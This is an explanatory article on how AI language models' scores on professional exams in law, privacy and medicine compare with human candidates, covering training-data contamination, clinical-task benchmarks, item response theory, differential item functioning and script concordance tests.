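Elsewhere in the paper he puts the overall figure for the last group at about the 48th percentile. The same set of answers put GPT-4 in the top tenth of one group and, on the written half, in the bottom sixth of another. The right group depends on the claim. Someone who says that a model did as well as a lawyer needs the last row, because the other rows include many people who never got a licence.

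VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. His estimates for the written half are the least secure, because they combine the bell-curve assumption with a score he doubts. The difference between February and July comes from the Illinois charts and depends on neither that assumption nor that score. The California figures also fit his last row. GPT-4's 297 out of 400 is roughly 1485 on a 2000-point scale, below the average of about 1550 for people who passed the California exam on their first attempt.

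### Results since 2025

Models have continued to struggle more with written work than with multiple-choice questions. The clearest case is the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates must be qualified as a judge, prosecutor, notary, attorney or legal counsel and have at least five years of relevant experience, so a pass would put a model well above a newly licensed lawyer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 exam. The team saw the questions only when the test began, kept to the human time limits and submitted the output of a single run. The models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates relied on memory.

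On the 50-question knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 70%. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 40%, but it answered only 30 questions because of limits on how fast the team could query it. It got 20 of those 30 right. The examining committee had expected scores above 90%.

For the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. They need 50 points out of 100 and must avoid fundamental errors. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and each made errors that would have disqualified it regardless of its score. GPT-4.1 earned 18 of the 20 points for constructing the judgment but none of the 30 for using legal provisions. It named the wrong kind of panel and discussed a legal problem that was not in the case. Claude cited articles that do not exist. The examiners remarked that GPT-4.1's text looked professional at first but not on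 close reading.

Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the same three judgments against the official criteria, and it gave them 88, 90 and 85 points. A team relying on automated marking would have reported three comfortable passes, so scores on written exams need to come from human examiners, preferably the official ones. The three models that took the exam date from 2025, and stronger models might well pass today. The contrast between the exam's parts is more likely to last than the exact marks. Karp and colleagues describe a similar result from Brazil's bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but did badly at drafting a petition.

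Models have done better on certification exams with no written part. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on official sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies people in American privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance. The association requires 300 points out of 500 but doesn't publish its scoring formula, so the researchers estimated the pass mark and treated about 83% or 84% correct as a certain pass. GPT-5 got 93% on American privacy law, 92% on AI governance, and 90% on both privacy management and privacy technology. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on average, while the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, averaged 65%.

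The ten models' lowest topic scores were on the technology exam, where they averaged 46% on emerging technologies, 51% on the privacy technologist's role in an organisation and 57% on privacy-enhancing techniques. Their weakest topic on the law exam was state privacy laws, at 66%. The topic scores need caution because they do not add up to the reported totals. GPT-5's topic scores on the technology exam come to 67 correct answers, but its reported total is 81. The sample exams are also on sale to the public and differ from the live ones, so the study is better evidence about performance on practice exams than about certification.

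In medicine, some models have come close to full marks. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, Da Silva, Roeder and colleagues gave ten systems the 2026 exam five times each. Of its 99 valid questions, Charcot, a Brazilian medical system, answered an average of 97% correctly, GPT-5 94%, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 91%, and the small GPT-4o-mini 74%. The study compared the models only with each other, so it does not show how they would rank among Brazilian medical graduates.

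Candidates for specialist medical training in Spain compete for a limited number of posts, so the entrance exam has no simple pass mark to compare a model against. *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 199 of 200 questions correctly at its highest effort setting, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 198. The average candidate got 131, based on thousands who chose to submit their answers to an exam-preparation company's app. Physicians who teach for that company got 194 without books or internet access. Both models beat both groups, so the choice of comparison group hardly matters here. But GPT-5.2 missed only one question, so the exam can no longer measure how far ahead it is, or whether its successor has improved.

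### When the questions are in the training data

Human candidates sit these exams without books, while a language model has trained on a huge collection of text, so Martínez compared GPT-4 to someone taking an open-book exam. Knowing the law from wide reading is legitimate for a model, as it is for a lawyer. Contamination is the narrower problem of a model having trained on the exam questions themselves. Past papers circulate on preparation sites, in forums and in textbooks, often with the answers, and developers collect much of that material as training data. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes, as a caveat to a recent comparison of medical AI tools, that the leading general models train on public data that include medical exams.

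A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model would answer a share *a* of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the exam. Its expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If *a* is 0.70 and *c* is 0.30, the score is 0.30 + 0.49 = 0.79. If the pass mark is 75%, memorisation has turned a fail into a pass. An outsider who sees only the 79% cannot tell that memorisation raised the score, and most developers do not let outsiders search their training data.

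An exam avoids the memorisation problem if it is held after the developer has finished collecting training data, the examiners wrote new questions and kept them secret until the day, and the model cannot search the web during the test. Spain's exam fits these conditions well. The health authorities released the 2026 exam on 25 January, and Carpio Salmerón and colleagues began their runs two days later with models that were already on the market. GPT-5.2 cannot have memorised the questions, so its score of 199 is much better evidence than the same score on a past exam.

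Models can still have some advantages on a new exam. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues note that models may recognise recurring question patterns or use cues in the answer options. They also found that the teachers answered all 24 image questions correctly without the images, so a perfect score on those questions is not evidence that a model can read a scan. Human candidates learn the same habits from practice papers, but few have read decades of exams in many languages.

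Researchers can also tune their methods too closely to past exams, even if the model never saw those exams in training. Karp and colleagues tried several ways of supplying their models with legal texts, and chose the most elaborate because it worked best on 249 questions from earlier years. With this method, GPT-4.1 scored 88% on those questions but 74% on the live exam, where a simpler search would have scored 84%. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Part may also be due to a change in the difficulty of the questions, which the examiners reported to the team. Without any search, GPT-4.1 fell only from 78% to 72%, so there is little sign that it had memorised the past exams.

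### From exam questions to clinical work

Even an uncontaminated exam score may not carry over to practice. Medical exam questions present a case in tidy prose with the relevant facts already chosen, whereas patient records are full of abbreviations and fragments. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on a benchmark of 87 tasks built from records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks include finding symptoms in a note, predicting a diagnosis, writing a summary and assigning billing codes.

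Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind BRIDGE, publicised the work in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, which gives the best model's score as 92 on medical exams and 44.8% on BRIDGE. In the paper, those scores belong to different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the American medical licensing exam and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE.

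The mistake barely changes the gap, but the gap is hard to interpret. The 92 is a score on multiple-choice questions. The BRIDGE figure is an average over tasks that use different scoring methods, so a score of 44 does not mean the model got 44% of its work right. The best results ranged from 9.9 for assigning standard codes to 87.6 for judging whether one clinical statement follows from another. Wu and colleagues had no clinicians do the tasks, so nobody knows what a resident or an attending physician would score, and a doctor without a codebook might do badly at coding too.

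Some of the gap also reflects unfamiliar instructions. With five worked examples added to each task, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 44.2 to 51.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest of all. The first scores evidently understated how well the models could interpret the notes. BRIDGE is good evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee high scores on clinical text, but it does not show that models handle such text worse than doctors do.

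Medical advice to the public also depends on the patient, who has to describe the problem and then act on the answer. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

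In this study the loss occurred in the exchange between the person and the chatbot. Someone who leaves out a symptom, or passes over the right suggestion among several, gets little benefit from the model's knowledge. Exam questions supply the missing facts that a doctor learns to draw out. The experiment is a fairer test of the models than BRIDGE because it has a control group and measures the outcome that matters to the user.

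Evidence on whether newer models have narrowed these gaps is limited. On the public leaderboard for *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, the best score without worked examples had risen only to 46.7 by April 2026. That score came from Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model with about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1. The closed models near the top were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so the small rise does not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 could do.

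Progress on clinical reasoning has been clearer. Researchers at Mass General Brigham score models on PrIME-LLM, a measure of clinical competence. Newer models generally did better than older ones, with scores ranging from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The three chatbots in the experiment by Bean and colleagues date from 2024. A current model may ask a worried patient better questions, but a higher exam score is not evidence that it does. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new models to find out.

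### The case for using exams

Despite these limits, professional exams have advantages that few AI benchmarks match. Examiners review the questions and correct their mistakes in public. The Spanish authorities withdrew six questions from the 2026 paper, replaced them from a reserve and published references to support the answers. Brazil's examiners withdrew one question and changed the official answer to another. Da Silva and colleagues had already flagged the question with the changed answer, because all ten systems gave the same supposedly wrong answer in every run. Answer keys can contain errors, but examiners have strong reasons to fix them because candidates' careers depend on the results.

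These exams also provide unusually good human results for comparison. Evaluators who pay people to take a benchmark cannot be sure those people try hard. Spanish candidates in 2026 had prepared for the exam and were competing for 9,276 training posts in medicine. An evaluator gets a large, highly motivated comparison group at no cost, though the average may come from volunteers, as it did in Spain.

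Exams also allow some comparison over time. Bar examiners convert raw marks to a common scale, so that a given score means about the same whether the paper was hard or easy. Researchers have tested models on the Spanish exam since the 2022 sitting, so several generations of models can be compared on papers of the same kind. The difficulty of the Polish exam varied from year to year, so small changes in scores may not reflect progress.

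Employers trust exam results largely because it is hard for a person to pass an exam whose questions are kept secret without learning the subject. This reason is weaker for a model, because a developer can train it on an enormous number of past questions. The reply is that this objection applies to every published benchmark, and that an exam with new questions and a written part is less open to it than most.

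Exams are most useful for ruling models out. GPT-4.1's zero for legal provisions is good evidence against using it to help draft judgments, because a system that cannot apply the law to a prepared case is unlikely to apply it to a messy one. A pass would have been much weaker evidence for using it, since the exam leaves out most of a judge's work.

A model that fails a professional exam can still do parts of the job well. Before the Polish exam, Karp and colleagues asked models to check the formal requirements of 101 appeals, including the filing date, the fee and whether the other parties had been notified. GPT-4.1 was correct about 98% of the time. The team expected large productivity gains from having models do these checks, as long as a person reviewed the results.

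## Question by question: do models and people find the same things hard?

GPT-4.1 checked the paperwork of Polish appeals almost without error but failed to draft a judgment, which is the order of difficulty a lawyer would expect. Examiners rely on this order when they infer that a candidate who answers hard questions could also answer easier ones, including those not on the exam. The inference is weaker for a model with a jagged profile, meaning that its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human order from easy to hard. Such a profile shows up in the answers to individual questions, not in the total score.

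### Ability, difficulty and odd answer sheets

Examiners often analyse individual answers with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The version that Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) use in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* gives the chance of a correct answer as

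*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the candidate's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker candidates from stronger ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing right. On a four-option question with *c* = 0.25 and *a* = 1, a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. A candidate two units more able has about a 91% chance, and one two units less able has about a 34% chance. In the simplest version, which fixes *a* at 1 and *c* at 0, the order of questions from easiest to hardest is the same for every candidate.

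Person-fit statistics measure how far one answer sheet departs from that shared order. If a candidate gets three of five questions right and they are the three easiest, the sheet matches the order exactly. Each pair of questions in which the candidate misses the easier one and gets the harder one right counts as an error. Someone who gets only the three hardest questions right has six such pairs, the maximum, and someone who gets the first, third and fifth right has three. Dividing by the maximum gives a figure between 0 and 1 (0.5 for the second candidate), so examiners can compare candidates with different totals.

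Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used four such statistics to tell AI answer sheets from human ones. They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on a high-school chemistry test and on 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam. They mixed each chatbot's sheets with students' sheets so that one sheet in 20 came from the chatbot. In all 24 comparisons (three chatbots, two tests and four statistics), the chatbots departed further from the expected order than the students did. The chatbots' answer patterns also differed from one another.

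The difference narrowed as chatbots made up more of the group, and when they produced a quarter of the answer sheets, most of the comparisons were no longer statistically significant. The statistics take the order of difficulty from everyone in the sample, so a large share of AI sheets pulls that order towards the AI's own. The number of students also fell from 380 to 60 in these comparisons, which makes any difference harder to detect. An odd answer sheet is not proof of AI use, because a student with a learning disability can produce one too. But the results show that the chatbots reached their total scores with a different pattern of right and wrong answers from most students.

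### Students and chatbots on the same chemistry test

Person-fit statistics show that an answer sheet is unusual but not which questions make it so. Test designers find those questions by looking for DIF, meaning unequal chances for equally able members of two groups. They routinely use it to catch unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose wording puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, a conference paper from June 2026, applied the method to students and chatbots. For each question they fitted the model

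logit *P* = *β*₀ + *β*₁·*R* + *β*₂·*G* + *β*₃·(*R* × *G*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. *R* is the number of other questions on the test that the respondent got right, which stands in for ability, and *G* is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. Each coefficient has its own job:

- *β*₀ sets the starting level, the log-odds for a student who got every other question wrong.
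- *β*₁ shows how much the odds improve with ability, much as a loading does in the straight-line model.
- *β*₂ detects an advantage or disadvantage for chatbots that is the same at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF.
- *β*₃ detects an advantage that grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises, which is called non-uniform DIF.

As an invented example, suppose a student with a certain *R* has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If *β*₂ is 1.5 and *β*₃ is 0, a chatbot with the same *R* has odds of about 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance. If *β*₃ is −0.1 instead, the chatbot's advantage disappears at *R* = 15 and becomes a disadvantage above that.

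The researchers used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken to prepare for their final exams, and a 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. Both included figures and formulas. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. They were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The chatbots received the whole test as a PDF and had to return only a list of final answers. The researchers counted skipped questions as wrong and left out students whose scores fell in ranges that no chatbot reached.

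They also tried the Mantel–Haenszel method, a simpler and more common way to find DIF. It sorts respondents into bands of similar ability, compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer within each band, and combines the results into one odds ratio. It flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam questions, while logistic regression, the model in the formula, flagged ten on each test.

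To find out which method to trust, Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots' answer sheets with those of randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Both groups now consisted of students, so any flag was a false alarm. Mantel–Haenszel raised false alarms on many questions, including several in 8–10% of runs. Logistic regression raised none on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged three questions in more than 10% of runs. More than 90% of students had answered each of these three correctly, and results on them barely correlated with results on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression only for questions where this correlation is at least 0.20.

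The methods also disagreed about whether the flagged questions favoured chatbots or people. Mantel–Haenszel flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but with the opposite sign every time. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as a reason to look for statistical artefacts. But noise would probably have reversed only some of the signs, so a swapped label in one of the analyses seems more likely. The signs from logistic regression are the credible ones, because they match the raw scores for all ten flagged questions on the chemistry test.

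On the chemistry questions, the average raw score was 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the average gap on individual questions was about 26 percentage points. The chatbots were ahead on 14 questions and the students on eight. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.07, so knowing which questions students found hard didn't help predict which ones the chatbots would miss. The table lists the eight flagged questions that subject experts discussed.

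| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the question involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting diagrams or labels of particles in solution |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Interpreting diagrams or labels of particles in solution |
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Knowing that dissolving salt separates ions |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Working from a gas volume to a mass |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Inferring amounts of gas from their volumes |
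| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking concentration as a solution changes |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states |

These percentages are not adjusted for ability. If the chatbots were better at chemistry than the students, they would do better on most questions even without DIF. Logistic regression adjusts for ability by comparing students and chatbots with the same score on the other questions. DIF analysis works best when most questions are neutral and only a few favour one group. Here nearly half the test shows DIF, so the score used for matching is itself a mixture of human and chatbot advantages.

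Two chemistry experts, one of whom leads the national team that analyses the final exams, studied the flagged questions and concluded that chatbots do well where fixed rules apply and are less prone to students' typical misconceptions. On question 17, for example, many students probably considered only the piece of metal, although the law of conservation of matter applies to everything in the experiment. The experts thought that chatbots did worse on questions that required reading images, noticing what a phrase implies, or carrying a calculation through several steps. In question 15, for example, the phrase "were measured under the same conditions" implies that the gas volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas.

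The explanation about images is the most convincing. The one about long calculations fits less well with question 16, which also has several steps but on which the chatbots far outscored the students. The instruction to return only final answers may also have hurt the older chatbots on calculations. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they began, and they did not examine the unflagged questions, which might have had similar features.

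The published scores also pool two generations of chatbots, whose overall results formed two separate clusters. A score of 48% on question 6 could mean that all six chatbots were right about half the time, or that the newer ones usually succeeded and the older ones usually failed. In the second case, developers have already fixed some of the weaknesses the table shows. The newer chatbots' high scores may also be partly due to contamination, as Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

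### How closely the orders of difficulty agree

Earlier evidence suggested that people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to models' errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, the latest being 2023 versions of GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They measured difficulty by people's estimates of how likely a person was to fail. The models got fewer answers right as difficulty rose, but they also made mistakes on easy tasks, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. A user who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers could still get a wrong answer to a sum like 3913 plus 92.

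The sums in that study had from one to 100 digits, and almost any solver does worse on the longest ones. Exam questions span a narrower range of difficulty, and models and people agree less on which are hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four sets of questions whose difficulty examiners had measured on real students. They used the simplest version of IRT to estimate how hard each question was for the models as a group. They then compared the models' difficulty ranking with the students' using rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.13 for 667 questions from the American medical licensing exam, 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, and about 0.3 for each of two sets of reading questions.

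Medicine and mathematics may differ because their questions are hard for different reasons. A medical question is often hard for students because few remember the fact it depends on, but a model trained on medical textbooks may recall rare facts as easily as common ones. Hard mathematics questions tend to involve more steps, and each step gives both people and models another chance to make a mistake.

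Säuberli and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty than the number of correct answers: the probability that a model assigns to the right option. They tested 18 open models on 549 questions in reading, American history and economics from a national assessment of American schoolchildren, and on 504 questions from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. Most models put nearly all the probability on one option, so they flattened the probabilities to match the spread of students' answers as closely as possible. Because they tuned this step on the same questions they used for the evaluation, their results are a best case.

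Even so, the correlation with the share of students who answered correctly never exceeded 0.56, the level it reached on the easiest Cambridge questions. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, models were more confident in the right answer when the question was harder for the children. In predicting which wrong answers students would choose, few models did better than a baseline that treated all wrong options as equally tempting. Säuberli and colleagues concluded that test designers should not replace students with models when trying out new questions.

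*The answer may vary* (Buhl, 2025) compared five models with clinical fellows, who are doctors in advanced specialist training, on 60 anaesthesiology questions. Each model answered every question 100 times. The fellows averaged 57% and the models between 58% and 85%. Question difficulty for the fellows correlated weakly with difficulty for three of the models (0.28 to 0.29) and not at all with difficulty for the two highest-scoring models. So the model that scored 58% did about as well as the fellows overall, but that does not mean it knew and lacked the same things. Some models gave the same answer every time, so their score on each question was either 0% or 100%, which tends to lower a correlation.

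Other results show much closer agreement. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, used six models as stand-ins for students on college algebra questions. The difficulties they estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those from human answers. This is strong evidence that questions can have a similar order of difficulty for a model and a group of students, at least in algebra and when the model's ability is close to the students'. But the model's scores varied much less than the students', and the difficulties estimated from its answers were in roughly the right order, though often far from the right values.

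*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable this agreement can be. The study compared eight model set-ups with 536 middle-school students on 15 fraction-subtraction problems. When the researchers simply asked the models to answer as a typical student would, the rank correlation with human difficulty ranged from 0.00 to 0.66. They then gave each simulated student a profile listing which of five skills the student had, such as borrowing from a whole number. When the profiles appeared in the same proportions as among the real students, the best set-up, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on, reached a correlation of 0.90.

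Profiles like these are useful to test designers who want to estimate the difficulty of new questions cheaply. They are weaker evidence that models and people find the same things hard, because the researchers described what the students could not do and the models inferred which problems such students would miss. A professional rank depends on how a model performs when it answers as well as it can, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues did not test.

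### Marking work and estimating difficulty

People and models also differ in which schoolwork they find hard to mark. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short written answers to ten questions. Disagreement between two trained human markers is the usual sign that an answer is hard to mark, but Hardy found no tendency for models to do worse where human markers disagreed more. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for the models. Models did worse on questions about reading passages than on science questions, because marking reading answers depends more on grasping what a child meant.

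The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten questions. On the scale Hardy used, the effect of human agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28, so a modest relationship in either direction is possible. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since it may reflect vague marking instructions. The result is still a warning for a school that plans to give a model the easy marking and keep the difficult marking for teachers, because the marking that teachers find easy may not be easy for the model.

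Models may not be able to warn users reliably about hard questions. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a university admissions test as easy, medium or hard. At its default setting, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy. The later GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them as hard, while the older GPT-4.1 labelled 43% as hard. The stronger models apparently treated questions as easy because they could answer them easily.

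Models' difficulty ratings were also a poor guide to their own mistakes. Li and colleagues paired questions a model had answered correctly with questions it had got wrong, and checked how often the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder. The average was 56%, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-5 reached 67%. The models saw the correct answer when they rated each question, which may have made hard questions look easier, so ratings made without the answer could be more informative. A lawyer can't rely on ratings like these to decide which of a model's answers to double-check.

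### When nearly every answer is right

Comparing what models and people find hard requires questions that models get wrong, and many exams now have few. Li and colleagues found that 75.6% of the medical licensing questions were answered correctly by at least 90% of their models. That share was 70.4% for the third of questions that medical students found hardest, which implies about 78% for the rest, so difficulty for students made little difference. It made a large difference in SAT mathematics, where the share was 32.2% for the hardest third and about 66% for the rest.

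Such high scores partly explain the low correlations. When almost every model answers two questions correctly, which one ranks as harder is mostly chance. GPT-5.2's 199 out of 200 on the Spanish medical exam is an extreme case, since one mistake cannot form a pattern. At that level, the difficulty of individual questions hardly matters for a claim about the score, because the model has answered nearly all of them correctly, easy and hard.

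High scores also partly ease the worry about jagged profiles. Li and colleagues looked for questions that were easy for students but that most of the models got wrong. They found none in two of their four question sets, and the rates in the other two were 0.4% and 1.3%. Almost all of the mismatch on these exams came from models succeeding where people struggled. But these figures describe the 21 models together, and a single model can still miss questions that most of the others get right. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the licensing questions correctly and got about 36 wrong, some of which may be questions that most students get right.

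Results like these also depend on which questions the researchers included. Li and colleagues left questions that relied on figures out of their SAT reading set. Zeinfeld and colleagues kept theirs, and the chatbots got question 6 wrong more than half the time, while 92% of students got it right. Models can score near the maximum on a test that leaves out images, sound and physical tasks and still fail at things that people find easy.

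When a model gets nearly every exam question right, it no longer matters for the exam itself whether models and people find the same questions hard, but it still matters for claims about skills or jobs. Item response theory (IRT) lets examiners use a person's answers to some questions to predict that person's chance on others along the same scale. Computer-adaptive exams use this to give stronger candidates harder questions and skip easy ones they would almost certainly get right. Skipping them is safe only if the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone who takes the test. A model may not share the human order, so evaluators who want to know whether it can do what a junior doctor does have to include the easy tasks as well.

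## Tests taken by novices, experts and models alike

A model's total score is hard to match to a human professional level if the model misses easy questions and answers hard ones. Evaluators can place the model with more confidence if people at several professional levels take the same test. In a known-groups comparison, evaluators first check that the test ranks groups in an order they already know, such as medical students, residents and attending physicians, from lowest to highest. Then they see where the model falls among those groups.

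Licensing exam results don't show whether an attending physician would do better than a new graduate, because most candidates take the exam at about the same point in their careers. If attending physicians and students both average 80% on a test, a model that scores 80% has matched both groups, so its score doesn't justify rating it at the attending level rather than the student level.

Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, compared three groups on a test of judgement in treating cancer with radiation. The 70 medical students averaged 51.6, the 38 residents 71.2 and the 47 radiation oncologists 76.7, which is the expected order, but the groups' scores overlapped. The standard deviations were 8.2, 9.5 and 6.1 points. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen resident would beat a randomly chosen student about 94% of the time, while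 an oncologist would beat a resident only about 69% of the time. On the same assumption, a model that scored 74 would be better described as ahead of about 62% of the residents and 33% of the oncologists than as performing at the level of either group.

Known-groups comparisons also have weaknesses. Lambert and colleagues dropped 20 of their 90 questions after seeing the responses, which can make a test seem to separate groups better than it would with new people. The method also assumes that the senior group is better. Choudhry and colleagues found that more experienced doctors often do worse on current medical knowledge, so a test on which residents beat attending physicians may be measuring knowledge correctly. Even if a test ranks people correctly, its scores may relate to skill differently in a model, which is a question of measurement invariance.

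### Weighing new information

The radiation oncology test was a script concordance test, a format that medical schools use to assess judgement under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. Candidates rate how much the fact strengthens or weakens the case for that diagnosis or treatment, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no change.

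Such questions often have no single right answer, so examiners give them to a panel of experienced doctors and award credit according to the panel's answers. In *Contribution of an Early Internal Medicine Rotation to the Clinical Reasoning Learning*, a French study of first-year residents, the panel was 18 specialists with more than ten years of practice, and each question was worth between 0 and 1 point. In the standard method, the credit for option *k* is

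*n*ₖ / *n*ₘₐₓ,

where *n*ₖ is the number of panel members who chose that option and *n*ₘₐₓ is the number who chose the most popular one.

Suppose nine of 18 panel members choose +1, six choose 0 and three choose +2. An answer of +1 earns the full point, 0 earns two thirds of a point and +2 earns one third. The panel members would average (9 × 1 + 6 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.33)/18, or about 0.78, and someone who picked among the five options at random would average 0.40. Experienced doctors therefore score well below 100% on these tests, so a candidate's score has to be compared with theirs.

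Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues built the largest comparison of this kind. They assembled 750 questions from ten sets used in different countries and specialties. Nine of the sets were previously unreleased, so contamination is unlikely to explain the models' scores. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. In the first version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of the four models, at 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), OpenAI's o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). Models matched or beat the students on several sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

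McCoy and colleagues later published results for ten models in *NEJM AI*. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The comparison with the human tiers gave the same result as before.

The models lost points mainly through overconfidence. They chose the ends of the scale too often and changed their estimates when a new fact should have made no difference. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) reports that they had particular trouble with irrelevant details, trying to explain what experienced clinicians quickly ignore.

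A model that answers +2 where the panel mostly chose +1 has the direction right and may just favour extreme answers, as many models do on personality questionnaires, whereas one that answers +1 where the panel chose 0 has misjudged the evidence. An evaluator could separate these two errors by merging the scale into three options (less likely, no change, more likely) and scoring the answers again. If the models then scored as well as the attending physicians, much of the original gap would come from how the models use the scale.

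The models in both versions date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but it is hard to guess by how much, because progress on this test has not matched progress on other benchmarks. For example, the older GPT-4o beat o1-preview, which was stronger on most other medical benchmarks.

### Patients in an emergency department

One of the same models outscored attending physicians in another study. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports o1-preview's results on 20 teaching cases in which the candidate writes up a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it in four stages. Two physicians marked the write-ups on a validated ten-point scale. Residents earned a perfect score on 16 of 72 write-ups (22%), attending physicians on 28 of 80 (35%), GPT-4 on 47 of 80 (59%) and o1-preview on 78 of 80 (98%). Attending physicians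 outscored residents, as expected, so the cases pass a known-groups check. But the scale rewards complete documentation, which gives an advantage to a model that writes fluently and doesn't tire.

In the study's strongest experiment, Brodeur and colleagues took 76 randomly selected real cases from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. They asked OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and two attending physicians to list possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so the blinding worked. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

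| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

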